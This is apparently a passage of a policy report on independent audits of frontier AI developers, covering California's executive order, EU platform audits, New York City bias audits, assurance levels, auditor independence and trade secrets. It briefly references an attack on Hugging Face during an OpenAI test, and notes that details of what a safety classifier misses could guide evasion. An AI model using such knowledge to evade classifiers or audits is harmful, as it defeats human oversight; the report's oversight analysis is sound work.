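On 18 September, nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued executive order N-9-26 to bring their deadlines forward. The agency must publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months early. It must complete the main work on the register 13 months early, by 1 December 2027, as Asianet Newsable reports in *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

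The order also asked officials and outside experts to consider stronger measures. One would require frontier developers to host a verification organisation in their laboratories for regular audits. Another would have such organisations verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that SB 53 requires, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026).

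Two developers had already promised something similar. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported. Because these promises are voluntary, either company can narrow or drop them. Their value also depends on what the evaluators may read and whom they may tell.

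An embedded evaluator would see events as they happen. METR's investigators arrived at OpenAI only after the attack on Hugging Face. An evaluator who worked there all year and could read the security alerts might have questioned the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. However, an evaluator who could check only whether the company followed its plan could not tell whether the plan worked, so she would also need the right to test it. She would also need to report to someone outside the company, because people find it harder to accuse colleagues they see every day.

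The experts' recommendations, published in November, go well beyond the September laws. The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, UA.News reports in *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. These changes would fix two weaknesses of the Illinois audit by giving auditors a public standard to apply and letting the state see what they found.

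None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

### What European platform audits ask

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires audits that cover whether mitigations are effective. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the systemic risks they create. Every year they must pay an independent auditor to judge whether they comply with this and their other duties under the Act.

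The rules on independence are stricter than those in Illinois. An auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to data and premises and answer its questions.

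The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures, and the platform has a month to adopt a report that explains how it will carry them out or why it won't. The platform must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. It can remove confidential passages from the public version, but the European Commission and the national regulator get the full text.

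These audits show how hard it is to give an opinion on effectiveness when the law provides no measure of it. Suppose a video platform reduces recommendations of self-harm videos to teenagers by 30%. The auditor can check the figure, but the Act has no standard for deciding whether 30% is enough or what a platform with proportionate measures would have achieved. She may have to rely on the platform's own benchmark, which makes her opinion little more informative than an Illinois opinion. If auditors choose their own benchmarks, two of them can reach opposite conclusions about the same measure.

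The overall audit opinion also does not show which duties a platform failed or how seriously. Under the Commission's rules for these audits, a negative conclusion on any one obligation makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform with missing entries in its advertising archive could receive the same opinion as one that ignored risks to children. Readers have to look up the conclusion on each duty. The conclusion on mitigation is usually the most interesting part of the report and the least certain.

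### What happened to New York City's bias audits

An audit requirement can also fail because companies decide it does not apply to them. New York City has enforced a law on automated hiring tools since July 2023. An employer that uses such a tool to screen candidates must have had it independently audited for bias within the past year and publish a summary of the results.

The audit consists of dividing the selection rate for each sex and racial or ethnic group by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.2 and keep using the tool, though it might face a discrimination lawsuit.

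For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports, under 5% of the employers, and 13 of the notices that the law requires for candidates. The missing reports do not prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does so. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or is ignoring the law.

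In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that New York City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

Illinois has avoided much of this problem. Its Act applies to companies above fixed levels of computing power and revenue, which leave less room for argument than "substantially assist". From January 2027 those companies must also file a disclosure statement with the state, which will publish a list of the filers. Anyone can then compare the list with the audit reports published online. A developer that doesn't file will be missing from the list, but few companies are this large and their competitors know who they are.

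### A scale for how much an audit proves

Two audits with the same conclusion can deserve very different amounts of trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much an auditor checked and how much they accepted without checking.

At the lower levels, the auditor depends more on information from the company and can mainly describe a particular system's properties. At higher levels, the auditor makes fewer assumptions and examines the company's other systems, its procedures and the full range of its risks. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for frontier AI in general. For the most advanced companies, they recommend the second level as a near-term goal. It covers the whole organisation, requires more non-public information and relies less on the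 company's statements. At the fourth level, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

In the earlier classifier log example, an auditor providing a low level of assurance might read the operator's log and accept that it is complete. With more access, she could compare the log with the records of the servers that run the model. The highest level of assurance remains a research project because, to rule out deception, she would also have to establish that the company had no other servers and had not altered both sets of records.

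Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have much more access than the "materials" in the Illinois Act. Depending on the level, this access includes the model's internals, the training process, the allocation of computing power, records of management decisions and interviews with staff. Auditors would give both kinds of opinion, because they would verify the company's claims and also judge its systems against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practices. They would cover models that the company never releases. They would also cover risks such as models facilitating self-harm, which the Illinois Act leaves out because it is limited to catastrophes.

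Under the proposal, an auditor would also state the conditions on which her conclusion depends, and the conclusion would lapse when one of them no longer held. Automatic checks would monitor parts that change quickly, such as the behaviour of an API. A major release or serious incident would trigger a new review, and matters that change more slowly, such as management, would get a thorough periodic assessment. An Illinois report, by contrast, could describe safeguards that the company had replaced months before anyone read it.

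Deeper audits cost more, and a fine has to be large enough to make companies pay for them. If a thorough audit took ten specialists six months and each earned $400,000 a year, salaries alone would come to $2 million. That is twice the maximum Illinois penalty for a first violation, so a company that cared only about money would skip the first audit. The maximum for later violations, $3 million, exceeds that cost. A company with billions in revenue would probably pay for the audit anyway to avoid bad publicity, but it would have little financial reason to choose a thorough auditor over a cheap one.

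The many contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* include people at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate AI companies or might sell them audits. These people know the work well and would also benefit if governments required more of it. Not all contributors endorse every claim in the paper.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

An auditor hired by the company she audits has a reason to be lenient, even if her fee for this year is fixed. Suppose she earns $2 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five more years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing all that work from 10% to 40%, it costs her an expected $3 million, which is more than this year's fee. There are few frontier developers, so she could not easily replace the client.

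Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. METR took no payment for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but refusing fees does not remove this pressure because the company still decides whom to invite.

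California's experts recommended that the state license auditors and revoke the licences of those who lose their independence. They also suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. Assignment is the better remedy, because an auditor could then write a harsh report without losing her next contract. Its success would depend on the officials who make the assignments, since companies could lobby them for a more lenient auditor. The experts also proposed a surcharge on auditors' fees to help pay for a public computing service. The surcharge would do little harm if audits were compulsory, but if they were voluntary it would give companies another reason not to hire an auditor.

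Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts, so that a company cannot shop around for easy terms, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also want a body that audits the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American non-profit that inspects the auditors of listed companies. Such a body could repeat a sample of safety tests and compare the results with the original reports, which would catch carelessness as well as favouritism. Neither Illinois nor California has such a body.

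### Too few experts

Few people can find a new jailbreak or judge whether an agent's sandbox is secure, and AI developers can usually pay them more than auditors can. If many states demand audits at once, audit firms may instead hire people who know how to check documents. AB 1405's partial exemption for accountants makes this more likely. Audits would then become the "checkbox exercise" that Brundage and colleagues warn against.

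The shortage is less serious for the audit that Illinois requires, because an accountant can check whether a company held the meetings, ran the tests and recorded the decisions it promised in its framework, and needs a specialist mainly to recognise when a test was too easy. Only a handful of companies will need an audit in 2028. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or hire subcontractors to cover the skills they lack. They also suggest an accreditation scheme with different tiers and specialities.

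The objection is a good reason to limit opinions on effectiveness to a few models and a few mitigations at first. A state could require deep testing of biological and cyber safeguards on each company's most capable model, and accept a compliance audit for the rest. If it required deep audits of everything immediately, it would get reports from people who could not have found the faults.

### Trade secrets

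Developers can fairly object that an auditor who sees the model's internals, training methods and safeguard details could leak them to a competitor or an attacker. A description of exactly what a classifier misses is nearly a set of instructions for evading it. The more companies an auditor serves, the more damage a theft of her files would do.

Brundage and colleagues point out that companies in other industries already manage similar risks when they open their files to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they pay to break into their systems. A company could show its most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. If nobody outside the company should read the material, an AI system could analyse it and report only the conclusions, although the auditor would then have to trust that system.

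Protective rules can also weaken the audit. Illinois lets a company forbid its auditor to copy or keep documents and restrict the auditor's notes. If the company later disputes a finding, the auditor may have nothing to support it, and a body that reviews auditors would have nothing to inspect. California's AB 1405 requires registered auditors to keep their reports and supporting documentation for at least ten years. If an audit firm used one audit for both states, the company's security rules might prevent it from meeting California's requirement.

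One way around this would be to keep the working papers in a locked archive on the company's premises and file their digital fingerprints with the state on the day the auditor signs. The company's secrets would stay on site, and a reviewer could check years later whether anyone had changed the papers. The law would have to give the auditor and the reviewer a right to return to the archive, because the company would otherwise control the only evidence of what the audit found.
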